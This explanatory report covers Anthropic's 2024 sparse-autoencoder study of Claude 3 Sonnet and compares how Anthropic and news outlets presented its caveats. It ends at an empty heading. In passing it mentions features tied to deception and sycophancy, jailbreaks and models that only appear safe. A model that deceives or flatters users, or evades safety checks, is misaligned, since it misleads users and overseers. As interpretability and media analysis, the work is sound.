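# How the Press Described Anthropic's 2024 Claude 3 Sonnet Interpretability Study as Mapping an AI Mind

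## What did Anthropic do to Claude 3 Sonnet?

Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The AI company Anthropic released it in March 2024. On 21 May 2024, Anthropic researchers published an interpretability study of the model, an attempt to work out what the numbers inside it represent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported the extraction of millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that people can match to concepts such as a famous bridge or a bug in a computer program. Anthropic announced the work to general readers the same day under the title "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", and news outlets then described the study as opening a black box, scanning a brain or mapping a mind.

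### Why engineers call a language model a black box

People call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its internals why it produced a particular output. In Anthropic's use of the term, a prompt goes into the model and a response comes out, but it is unclear why the model gave that response instead of another.

Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* that a language model consists of an input layer, a series of hidden layers and an output layer. At each hidden layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the company that runs the model can inspect all of them. In a summary of its earlier research, Anthropic pointed out that its staff can record all the neurons of a network at once, silence or stimulate them, and test the network on any input. Even with this access, they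 do not know what the numbers mean.

A single neuron, the unit whose activation is one number in the list, usually doesn't stand for a single concept, so researchers can't understand the model just by labelling its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons "polysemantic", which means having many meanings. The "monosemanticity" in the titles of the two Anthropic papers is the opposite property, in which a unit has only one meaning.

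### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Templeton and colleagues built their study on two hypotheses about where the concepts are, if they are not in the neurons.

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its space of activations. A list of three numbers picks out a point in three-dimensional space, and a list of several thousand picks out a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the list. The hypothesis also holds that when several concepts are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from older work on word vectors, where researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and got a vector close to the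 one for "queen".

The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. These directions overlap a little, so when one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. This interference is rare enough for the network to tolerate if most features are absent most of the time.

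Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a small network trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. They varied how often the features occurred. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neurons in such a network have to be polysemantic because it stores more features than it has neurons.

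A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single neuron that is either on or off, in a model facing four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always chooses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training reduces the loss, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. Because of this result and failed attempts to train cleaner models, the team stopped trying to build a language model with readable neurons and decided to take a finished model apart instead. Other researchers are still working on designs that would avoid superposition. *Understanding AI from the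 Inside* (2026), a review of the field, covers this work and treats superposition as something that present architectures permit, not as an inevitable property of deep networks.

Both hypotheses remain unproven. Tom Henighan, who led the dictionary project at Anthropic, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a month before the Sonnet paper, that superposition may very well be wrong. He compared it to caloric, the heat fluid of early physics, which did not exist but helped Sadi Carnot develop the theory of heat engines. Templeton and colleagues are slightly more favorable. They call features and superposition a pragmatically useful theory but concede that researchers have not tested it very much.

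### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If both hypotheses hold, reading an activation means finding the model's directions and working out which few of them are in use for each piece of text. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. Anthropic chose to tackle it with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a few entries in a very large set. In this report, "dictionary" means the autoencoder and "features" means its entries. The dictionary works on recorded activations and does not change the language model.

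Anthropic says neurons combine into features, and features into a complete internal state, just as letters combine into words and words into sentences.

The researchers begin by scaling the activations so that their average squared length equals $D$, the number of entries in the list. Call one scaled activation $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder, the first of the dictionary's two layers, computes a score for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

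$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ plus a constant, and each feature has its own weights and constant. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature is either off, at exactly zero, or on to some positive degree.

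The decoder, the second layer, then tries to rebuild the activation from those scores:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Each feature has its own direction, $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's score, then adds the results and a constant list $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ to produce a copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

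At the start of training the weights are arbitrary and the copies are bad. Training adjusts all of them to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the recorded activations:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the distance between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty that grows with the total amount of feature activity. It makes the autoencoder "sparse" by favoring combinations that use few features. Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful answer, because with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same activation. The factor $\ell_i$ is the length of the feature's direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$. Without this factor, training could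 avoid the penalty by shrinking every score and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the copy unchanged. The number $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues used 5, a value that is meaningful only for activations scaled in their way.

### A worked example with three numbers

In this example, whose labels and values are all invented, a model's middle layer holds three numbers. A token in a sentence about a bridge in San Francisco produces the activation $\mathbf{x} = (2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.1)$. The dictionary has five features, two more than the layer has dimensions. To keep the arithmetic short, every feature's direction has length 1, the encoder's weights equal those directions, the encoder's constant is −0.2 for every feature, and the decoder's constant is zero.

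| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| San Francisco | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Korean text | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Errors in code | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.74 | 0 |
| Legal contracts | (0, −0.8, −0.6) | −1.06 | 0 |

The first sum, for instance, is $0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 1.0 - 0.2 = 1.8$. Two features survive ReLU, and the decoder adds them up:

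$$1.8 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 0.8 \times (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0) = (1.72,\ 0.96,\ 0)$$

That is close to (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) but not equal to it. The three differences are 0.28, 0.04 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.09.

Setting "bridges" to 2.0, "San Francisco" to 1.0 and "Korean text" to 0.1 reproduces the original exactly. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a reasonable value for so small a case, this perfect copy has no error and a penalty of $0.4 \times 3.1 = 1.24$. The rough copy has an error of 0.09 and a penalty of $0.4 \times 2.6 = 1.04$, so its total is lower, at 1.13. It also leaves out "Korean text", which is irrelevant to an English sentence about a bridge. However, it sets both active features 0.2 too low, a known side effect of the penalty, which researchers call shrinkage.

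The first number of the activation, 2.0, comes partly from "bridges" and partly from "San Francisco", so anyone who watched only that number would see it rise for both. This is a simple example of a polysemantic neuron, and the dictionary separates its two meanings.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had first made the method work in October 2023, on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations and studied one set of 4,096 closely. They found features for DNA sequences and Arabic script, among others. They preferred the sparse autoencoder to more powerful kinds of dictionary learning partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot use. A separate group that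 included Hoagy Cunningham, later a co-author of the Sonnet paper, reached similar results at about the same time. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), describes features active only on apostrophes or only on the word "the". Nobody yet knew whether these results would carry over to a model that people use for work.

Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle-sized model in Anthropic's range, and the team studied the same version that customers were using. They took activations only from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total of everything the earlier layers have put out. Templeton and colleagues chose it because it is smaller than the alternative they considered, so training on it takes less computation. Because it is a sum, it should also combine features that are spread across several earlier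 layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold abstract concepts, which are less tied to particular words.

The activations came from the model processing ordinary text similar to parts of its initial training data. The sample contained no images and none of the human-and-assistant conversations that the finished product is mainly used for.

The team trained three dictionaries on these activations, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About two thirds of the features in the largest never became active in a test on ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (fewer than one in 100,000 for the largest), and together these active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

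The features might merely have duplicated individual neurons, because the residual stream collects the output of neurons in the earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues checked this by comparing a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

The researchers also used a technique called steering, in which they set a chosen feature to an artificially high or low value while the model ran, to see how its output changed. They changed that feature's value in the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations at every token, added back the part that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, and ran the later layers on the result.

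### The results that the paper lists

Templeton and colleagues put six key results at the head of their paper.

- Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models.
- Scaling laws can guide the training. These are regular relationships between the computing power spent and the result: in trial runs the loss fell approximately as a power law as computing power grew, and the best number of features and of training steps rose in a similarly regular way. The team used this to plan the 34-million run.
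- The features are highly abstract. Many are multilingual, responding to the same concept in different languages, and multimodal, responding to it in images as well as text, even though the dictionaries had learned from text alone. They also generalise between the concrete and the abstract, so that one feature responds both to code with a security flaw and to a general discussion of security flaws.
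- How often a concept occurs appears to be systematically related to the size of dictionary needed to find a feature for it. Rarer concepts take larger dictionaries.
- Features can be used to steer large models. With a feature for transit infrastructure held at five times its usual maximum, for example, Sonnet mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge had a stranger effect.
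- Some features relate to safety concerns, among them deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias and dangerous content.

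## How did Anthropic itself describe the result?

Anthropic used the language of maps and minds from the first day, so journalists did not have to invent it. The company published a paper for researchers and, for general readers, a website post titled "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model". The post ended with a link to a policy memo of the same title, and a later information sheet for business customers used the phrase as a heading. In their acknowledgments, Templeton and colleagues thank Anthropic's communications team for supporting the public presentation of the work and its policy team for help with a "policy 2-pager".

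### The paper and the post

The paper's subtitle, "Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet", describes what the team did and what it produced. In the opening, the team writes that it is "pleased to report extracting high-quality features" from the model. In the third paragraph, Templeton and colleagues call the research "very preliminary". This warning comes among remarks on features connected with possible harms, such as deception, and seems to be mainly about those. In the discussion near the end, they call their investigation of the same features "extremely nascent".

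The paper itself uses some mental vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues write that one feature can "make Claude believe" that correct code will fail. When they set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself, which they thought suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

In the post, Anthropic uses the word "mind" only in the title and in the name of the linked memo, and it never uses "brain". It puts quotation marks around "thinking" when it writes about the model, but not around "understand" when it says that Claude can "understand and wield a wide range of concepts".

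The word "map" is better supported. The researchers could measure a distance between two features by comparing the neurons involved in each, and they drew charts with similar features close together. Near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge they found others for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. Near "inner conflict" they found relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". Anthropic concluded that the model's organisation of concepts matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat". It added that this might explain Claude's skill with analogies, but the post reports no experiment to test that. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) had already used the map metaphor for networks that classify images.

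Anthropic describes the result most exactly in the middle of the post, where it says it has "a rough conceptual map" of the model's "internal states halfway through its computation". This is much narrower than the post's title, since the map is rough and covers the model's states at only one point between prompt and answer.

Anthropic also explains in the post that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help", because the numbers inside have no clear meaning. The dictionary gave researchers a way to label patterns among those numbers, so by Anthropic's own account, "opening the black box" describes the achievement poorly.

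Anthropic's posts also treated features as concepts, a less visible change from the paper's wording. In the paper, a feature is an entry in the dictionary, and the researchers have to argue that it matches a concept. They did this in detail for selected features and checked others by random sample. Anthropic says in the post's second sentence that it has "identified how millions of concepts are represented" inside the model. A few days later, in *Golden Gate Claude*, its announcement of a demonstration version of the model, the company wrote that it had found millions of concepts in Claude's "mind", "which we call 'features'". The dictionaries had millions of entries, but nobody had checked that millions of them matched concepts.

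### "The first ever detailed look"

Anthropic's largest claim in the post was that the study was the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". It made this claim in the opening paragraph and again directly after the phrase about a rough map. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* quoted the line as something the researchers had written in their new paper, and so presented a line from the company's announcement as a research finding.

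Bricken and colleagues had already looked inside a one-layer language model in 2023, so the claim can't mean that nobody had done this before. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that other researchers then applied similar techniques to "somewhat larger and more complex models". Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning back to Olshausen and Field's work on images, in which the dictionary entries served as a model of biological neurons. Yun and colleagues applied a version of it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in 2021.

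Templeton and colleagues also point to considerable earlier work with linear probes, another way to study a model's internals. To build a probe, researchers choose a concept in advance, compare the model's activations on examples with and without it, and take the difference as a direction. Researchers had also used directions found this way to steer models.

The Sonnet study differed in two ways. A dictionary yields millions of directions at once without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand, which gives some content to the word "detailed". The team also applied the method to the exact model that customers were using at the time. Anthropic's claim is plausible with the words "detailed", "modern" and "production-grade", but readers who dropped those words when retelling it made a false claim.

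The paper's own comparison is more modest. Templeton and colleagues say that earlier dictionaries had been trained on models that were small by current standards, and that Sonnet is much larger than the models "typically" studied in steering experiments. In the post, Anthropic speaks of "many orders of magnitude" and compares the step to going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V. Outsiders can't put a figure on the difference because Templeton and colleagues withhold Sonnet's size and leave the units off some plots, for reasons of safety and competition. Because Sonnet was a closed model, only Anthropic, or someone it gave access, could have been first to study it in this way.

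### What Anthropic told policymakers and businesses

Gizmodo quotes from an Anthropic "memo on its findings", and TIME from the company's "summary of the findings", which is probably the same document. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, Anthropic says researchers could begin to understand the model's behavior by seeing which features respond to an input, which would give them "insight into the model's 'reasoning' for how it arrived at a given response".

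The memo's "begin to" and its quotation marks around "reasoning" soften that claim, but it still goes further than the post, where Anthropic says that knowing which representations a model uses "doesn't tell us how it uses them". A list of active features shows what the model has represented at one layer. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how some features cause others, and eventually the output.

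In the passages in TIME, Anthropic was hopeful but cautious about safety. It said that the research was at an early stage and that manipulating features "may provide a promising avenue for directly impacting the safety of AI models". It added that suppressing certain features might prevent jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into bypassing its safeguards.

The company also made the comparison with a brain scan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that the steering experiments suggested progress towards "an X-ray, or an MRI" of a model. He said the company would like to be able to look inside a model, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone".

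Anthropic's undated sheet for business customers, *Unlocking AI understanding*, refers to the Golden Gate demonstration in the past tense, so Anthropic must have finished it after May 2024. Its main comparison is with the brain. It says that nobody understands how large language models work, just as neuroscientists are far from understanding the brain, and that dictionary learning is to a model roughly what MRI and EEG are to a patient. It also says the method lets people work out what models are "thinking", though only "to some limited degree".

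Some of the sheet is hard to reconcile with the paper. Anthropic says its team "pioneered" the use of dictionary learning to study AI models, which leaves out the 2021 work that the paper credits. Anthropic also says it might "in future" be able to manipulate features, but a few paragraphs later describes having already done so.

Anthropic makes its boldest promise to companies in regulated industries such as finance, writing that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail for how a model came to produce a specific ...". Templeton and colleagues did look at intermediate steps in a few worked examples, including one multi-step inference, but these are very far from a record of steps that a bank could show its regulator. The promise depends on work that Anthropic had told general readers was still to be done.

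### Which caveats survived

Most of the post's caveats are in its last substantive paragraph, which begins "But the work has really just begun." Anthropic says there that the features it found are a small subset of the concepts the model has learned, and that finding a full set with current techniques would be too expensive, because it would take far more computation than training the model did. It adds that the researchers still have to find the circuits, the connections through which features act on one another, and to show that the safety-related features can make a model safer.

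Anthropic states these serious limits plainly. Earlier in the post, it also says that having a feature for sycophantic praise doesn't mean Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be". This repeats the paper's warning against reading too much into the mere existence of such features.

What is missing is almost everything about how good the dictionary is.

| Caveat in the paper | Post for general readers | Sheet for businesses |
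|---|---|---|
| The features are far from a complete set | Yes | No |
| A complete set would cost more computation than training the model | Yes | No |
| How the model uses the features remains unclear | Yes | No; promises an audit trail |
| Any benefit to safety is unproven | Yes | In part, through "might" and "could" |
| The dictionary reproduces the activations only in part | No | No |
| Many of the features in the larger dictionaries were dead | No | No |
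| The team had trouble measuring how sensitive features are | No | No |
| There is no agreed standard for judging a dictionary | No | No |
| The theory of superposition has had little testing | No; states it as fact | No; states it as fact |
| The dictionaries learned from text without chatbot conversations | No | No |

Anthropic does not mention reconstruction error in the post, and suggests there was none by writing that a few active features are enough to represent "any internal state of the model". Templeton and colleagues call the result an "approximate decomposition", which explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic's comparison with spelling makes the omission worse because an activation, unlike a word made up of letters, includes a remainder that the dictionary failed to capture.

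A caption in the post describes "a feature sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" and lists mentions in several languages, and an image, that activate it. These examples show that the feature can respond to the bridge in many forms, but they don't show how often it fails to activate when the bridge comes up. That is what the paper means by sensitivity, and Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring it rigorously.

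A post of this length couldn't reasonably explain shrinkage or features spread across layers, but it could easily have included a sentence saying that the dictionary gives an imperfect copy. Anthropic left out the caveats that bear on whether the work already done is accurate. The ones it kept are mostly about how much work remains, and a reader can accept all of them while still believing that the finished part is accurate.

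### The title's later life, and an abstract in 2026

The post's title was still in use in 2025. *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Lawfare's announcement of a podcast episode, listed "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model" as one of two "research papers" under discussion. Batson, the guest, co-authored the actual paper. The other title listed was that of a later Anthropic post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). By then the company had stopped putting words like "think" in quotation marks, and it wrote of "knowing how models like Claude think". The interpretability team's current page goes further, describing a method for "turning Claude's thoughts into text" and a "mental workspace" inside the model.

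In May 2026 the paper appeared on arXiv, a server for research papers, with an abstract that the 2024 web page had lacked. The abstract made the paper more guarded, because it ends with two limitations after six sentences of methods and results. Templeton and colleagues write that they have not found all the features, and that they have no rigorous way to test whether the ones they did find "faithfully capture model computations".

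The team had already made both admissions in the limitations section of the 2024 paper, where they wrote that it was unclear what the "ground truth" would be and that the quantity they optimised was only a proxy for interpretability. But readers had to get most of the way through a very long web page to find this, and many people read only a paper's abstract.

In its post for general readers, Anthropic wrote that the features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations, because manipulating features changed the model's behavior in matching ways. These steering experiments are evidence that features can affect what the model does. But Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to push a feature beyond any value seen in the training data to get an interesting effect, so the experiments are weaker evidence about what a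 feature does at its ordinary values.

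## What did the news reports say, and which caveats did they pass on?

Several of the journalists who covered the study worked mainly from Anthropic's post and occasionally consulted the paper. Of the six news reports that allow a close comparison, none includes the caveats about the dictionary's quality that Anthropic left out of the post, and most also omit caveats that the post included. Two longer features, in WIRED and the New York Times, also matter because other outlets borrowed from them.

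### Headlines and the articles under them

The boldest headline was AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024), which appeared two days after the study. In the opening sentence, though, AIwire credits Anthropic only with "a big step towards opening that box". The researchers answered "no" when Steven Levy of WIRED asked them whether they had solved the black box problem.

Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) has a similar gap between headline and text. Axios wrote in the first sentence that the researchers had "mapped portions of the 'mind'" of one of their AIs. The headline leaves out "portions" and changes "mind" to "brain", without the inner quotation marks. In its own follow-up that week, Anthropic wrote more modestly that it "began to map out" the model's inner workings. At many outlets an editor writes the headline, not the reporter, which may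 explain some of these differences, but many people read only the headline.

Ars Technica also promised more in its headline than in its article. The headline, which the blog beSpacific kept when it reprinted the opening, was *Here's what's really going on inside an LLM's neural network*. The article describes a method for "at least partially explaining" how the model's artificial neurons produce its answers.

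TIME was more careful. Perrigo (2024) ran under the headline "No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That", and the "could" is fair to the article. His main metaphor is the brain scan, and TIME illustrated the piece with a stock picture of a blue "high tech brain". VentureBeat put Claude's belief that it was a bridge in its headline, but mostly used the metaphor of a mind, reporting that researchers had for the first time got "a glimpse into the inner workings of the AI mind".

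Gizmodo and GZERO Media both used the image of a black box in their headlines. Ropek's article for Gizmodo, *New Anthropic Research Sheds Light on AI's 'Black Box'*, offered only "some clues" in the line under the headline. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* is just as restrained. The Decoder, an AI news site, used the most modest image, describing Anthropic as shining a candle into the box.

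The tone of a headline did not predict how careful the article was. Gizmodo and GZERO Media ran two of the mildest headlines, but their articles mentioned none of the six caveats compared below. Axios quoted the paper's own list of limitations under one of the boldest headlines.

### Whom the reporters interviewed

Of the six outlets, only TIME reported its own interviews. Perrigo spoke to Chris Olah, who led the research as head of Anthropic's interpretability team, and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Olah said that if people really understood these systems, they might be able to tell a safe model from one that only appears safe, but that "this would require a lot of progress". In the article, nobody from outside Anthropic comments on the work.

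Axios, VentureBeat and AIwire report no interviews. They quote only Anthropic's publications and Claude's answers in the experiments, so every judgment in their articles about how much the study achieved is either Anthropic's or the reporter's own.

Gizmodo took its human detail from WIRED. Besides the memo, it quotes a long paragraph in which Levy describes the neurons that showed Claude was "thinking" about the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the millions of features "a sort of Rosetta Stone". Gizmodo repeated this image, WIRED's most enthusiastic, without the qualifications around it. It left out the researchers' "no" and Levy's quote from David Bau, a researcher outside Anthropic, about how much of the model the method could cover.

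GZERO Media quoted an outside expert, MIT professor Jacob Andreas, from Kevin Roose's report in the New York Times. Andreas compared interpretability with medicine, where basic knowledge of how people work has helped to cure diseases, and said that knowledge of how models work will help people notice problems and control the models better. He was well placed to comment, since he had co-written earlier work on describing the units of image networks in words, which Templeton and colleagues cite. But the quotation is about the promise of the whole field, so readers don't learn whether he thought Anthropic's dictionary was any good. GZERO Media introduces it with the hope that AI companies will "soon" have much more control over their models, but Andreas gives no date in the quoted passage.

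Gizmodo was the only one of the six to warn readers about Anthropic's interests. Ropek ends by noting that a for-profit company may have business reasons for presenting its research the way it does, and he invites readers to judge the public paper for themselves. The warning is sensible, but the paper is too long and technical for most people to judge, and he doesn't suggest what to look for.

### Six caveats, report by report

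The comparison covers six points, all of which Templeton and colleagues make in the paper.

- The features they found are a small part of those in the model.
- A full set would take more computation than training the model did.
- They studied only one layer, in the middle.
- The dictionary reproduces the model's activations incompletely.
- The labels are uncertain. A feature may stand for something narrower than the concept people named it after, and it often responds to looser associations when it is only weakly active.
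- Nobody has shown that any of the features is useful for safety.

A report gets a "yes" for a caveat if the writer states it anywhere in the text, even in passing or without presenting it as a limitation. For the safety caveat, the writer has to say that the benefit is still unproven, so a hopeful "might" or "could" is not enough. For the label caveat, the writer has to say that a feature may not match the concept it is named after.

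| Report | Small part of the features | Full set costs more than training | One layer | Incomplete reconstruction | Uncertain labels | Safety use not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's post | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TIME | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Axios | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| VentureBeat | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIwire | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
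| Gizmodo | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| GZERO Media | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The sample is six English-language articles chosen by hand. It leaves out the features in WIRED and the New York Times, so the counts apply only to these six articles and not to the press in general.

Half of the reports said that the study had found only a small part of the model's features. Two mentioned the cost of finding the full set, and two named the layer studied. Only TIME made clear that the benefit to safety was unproven. None mentioned that the dictionary reproduced the model's activity imperfectly or that the feature labels might be wrong.

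No report passed on a caveat that Anthropic's post left out. The post omitted the paper's caveats about the dictionary's quality, and Anthropic is responsible for that omission. The post did include the other four caveats, but reporters dropped them one by one. The outlets are responsible for those omissions, although Anthropic made the caveats easier to miss by putting most of them at the end of a long post.

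Some of these codings are debatable. VentureBeat and AIwire get a "yes" for the layer caveat because they report that the features came from the model's middle layer. Neither adds that the researchers left the other layers unexamined, and a reader who doesn't know what a layer is would be unlikely to notice a limitation. Anthropic's post has the same weakness. Under a stricter rule, the whole column would be "no".

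Axios wrote that models "might some day" be easier to control and "with luck, less dangerous", and VentureBeat wrote that the research could "eventually" bring trustworthy AI closer. Both would get a "yes" in the safety column if such hedges counted. Readers are rightly told that the benefits lie in the future, but not that the researchers had yet to test whether the features could deliver them.

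Perrigo comes closest to questioning the labels when he writes in TIME of features that the researchers "believed to be related to safety". The hedge is small, and elsewhere in the article he says without qualification that features correspond to concepts.

### Caveats that lost force or came late

The news reports best preserved the caveat that the study had found only some of the model's features, but some versions were much weaker than others. Templeton and colleagues think it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". Taken literally, that would mean they had found no more than about one feature in a hundred. TIME kept the sense of scale by writing that the number found was "nowhere near" the true one. Axios called the features "just a fraction of the whole model", which could mean as many as half.

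The caveat about computing power changed slightly in meaning. In the paper, it applies to finding all the features in all the layers. Anthropic didn't mention layers in its post, and TIME and Axios did not restore that detail. TIME helped general readers by adding a rough price for training Claude, in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios softened the claim by writing that finding a full set of features "might" take more computing power than training, whereas Anthropic had written in the post that it would.

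In TIME, Perrigo left most of the caveats until late in the article. He mentions the early stage of the research in the ninth of fourteen paragraphs, and all three of the article's caveats in the table appear in the thirteenth. Before that, he writes that the findings "could have big implications" for the safety of present and future systems. The article ends with Olah's comment that interpretability used to be "on its own island", far from AI safety research, and that this is no longer true.

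Axios put its caveats under the label "Yes, but", between the explanation of the method and the closing lines, where they are easier to find than in a paragraph deep in a longer article. It also added that researchers may have to catalogue each language model's features separately, a limit that Anthropic's post doesn't mention.

Of the six outlets, only Axios quoted the paper's section on limitations, choosing the passage where the researchers admit that they "don't have an estimate of how many features there are". A few paragraphs earlier, Templeton and colleagues explain that they lack a clear standard for judging a dictionary. A journalist could easily prefer the first admission because it is easy to understand, while the second requires explaining what a dictionary is supposed to do.

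VentureBeat gave its main caveat in the fourth paragraph, calling the research very early and limited in scope. It returned to the study's limits only in its last sentence, quoting Anthropic's remark that the work "has really just begun". It left out the rest of Anthropic's paragraph, which covered the cost, the missing circuits and the unproven use for safety.

None of the six reports mentioned the missing circuits or passed on Anthropic's warning that the features alone don't show how the model uses them. Most of the reports begin with the problem that nobody can explain why a model gives a particular answer, and the warning bears directly on that problem. Gizmodo gives readers the opposite impression by quoting the memo's promise of insight into the model's "reasoning" without the post's warning.

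### Why nobody mentioned the imperfect copy

The six reports probably leave out reconstruction error because they never mention the network it applies to. Anthropic trained a second network to copy the activations of the first, and reconstruction error measures how much the copy differs from the original. Anthropic's post doesn't mention the second network either, and describes dictionary learning as a technique that "isolates patterns".

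The Decoder explains in two sentences that the method involves training a separate neural network to reconstruct the activations of one layer "as compactly as possible", and that the trained weights form the dictionary. It doesn't say how close the reconstruction comes, though it could have given the figure in one more clause.

TIME explained the method differently and got the order of events wrong. In Perrigo's account, the researchers picked a concept and then looked for the neurons that fired together when it came up, which describes a linear probe better than dictionary learning. In the study, the features came first, and people or another AI model then looked at the text that activated each one and proposed a label. The order matters for the caveat about labels, because a label proposed afterwards is a guess that needs checking, whereas one chosen before the search would be correct by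 design.

### Wording that came from Anthropic

Much of the language that looks like press exaggeration came from Anthropic. Axios, VentureBeat and AIwire all repeated the claim of a "first ever detailed look" inside a modern model, attributing it to the company or its researchers. TIME said in its own words that the team had used this technique on a frontier language model for the first time. This narrower claim is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that nobody had looked inside such a model by other means.

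VentureBeat and AIwire also reprinted Anthropic's comparison with spelling, which suggests that features account for everything in the model's internal states. AIwire included the preceding sentence too, where Anthropic claimed that a few active features can represent "any internal state of the model".

Five of the six reports used the same example, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Axios, VentureBeat, AIwire and GZERO Media list neighbours from Anthropic's post, including Alcatraz, the governor of California or the film *Vertigo*, and Gizmodo has a similar list from WIRED. Templeton and colleagues describe a wider neighbourhood, in which features become less related with distance: first places in San Francisco, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further out the wine region of Médoc and the Isle of Skye. None of the six reports mentions those more distant places.

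The bridge feature is also unusually clear. The researchers chose it as one of four features that were straightforward to interpret, and they warn in the paper that the four are "not intended to be a representative example" of the rest. Anthropic didn't repeat this warning in the post. Someone who read about the bridge feature in five different articles would have had good reason to think the millions of other features were just as clear.

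The brain-scan metaphor came at least partly from the company, since Amodei used it with TIME and Anthropic used it in the sheet for businesses. It appears twice in Perrigo's article. In the third paragraph, he writes in his own voice that researchers had developed a technique for "essentially scanning the 'brain'" of a model. Amodei's remark comes five paragraphs later and is more tentative, since he speaks only of "starting to make progress" towards such a scan.

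Outlets sometimes kept Anthropic's qualifiers and sometimes dropped them. VentureBeat used "a rough conceptual map" as a subheading and explained that the map showed the model's states halfway through the computation. It also quoted in full the statement that the model's organisation of concepts matches human notions of similarity "at least somewhat". AIwire left out that qualifier and wrote that the organisation "corresponds to the human understanding of similarity", which suggests a closer match than Anthropic claimed.

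### Wording that the outlets added

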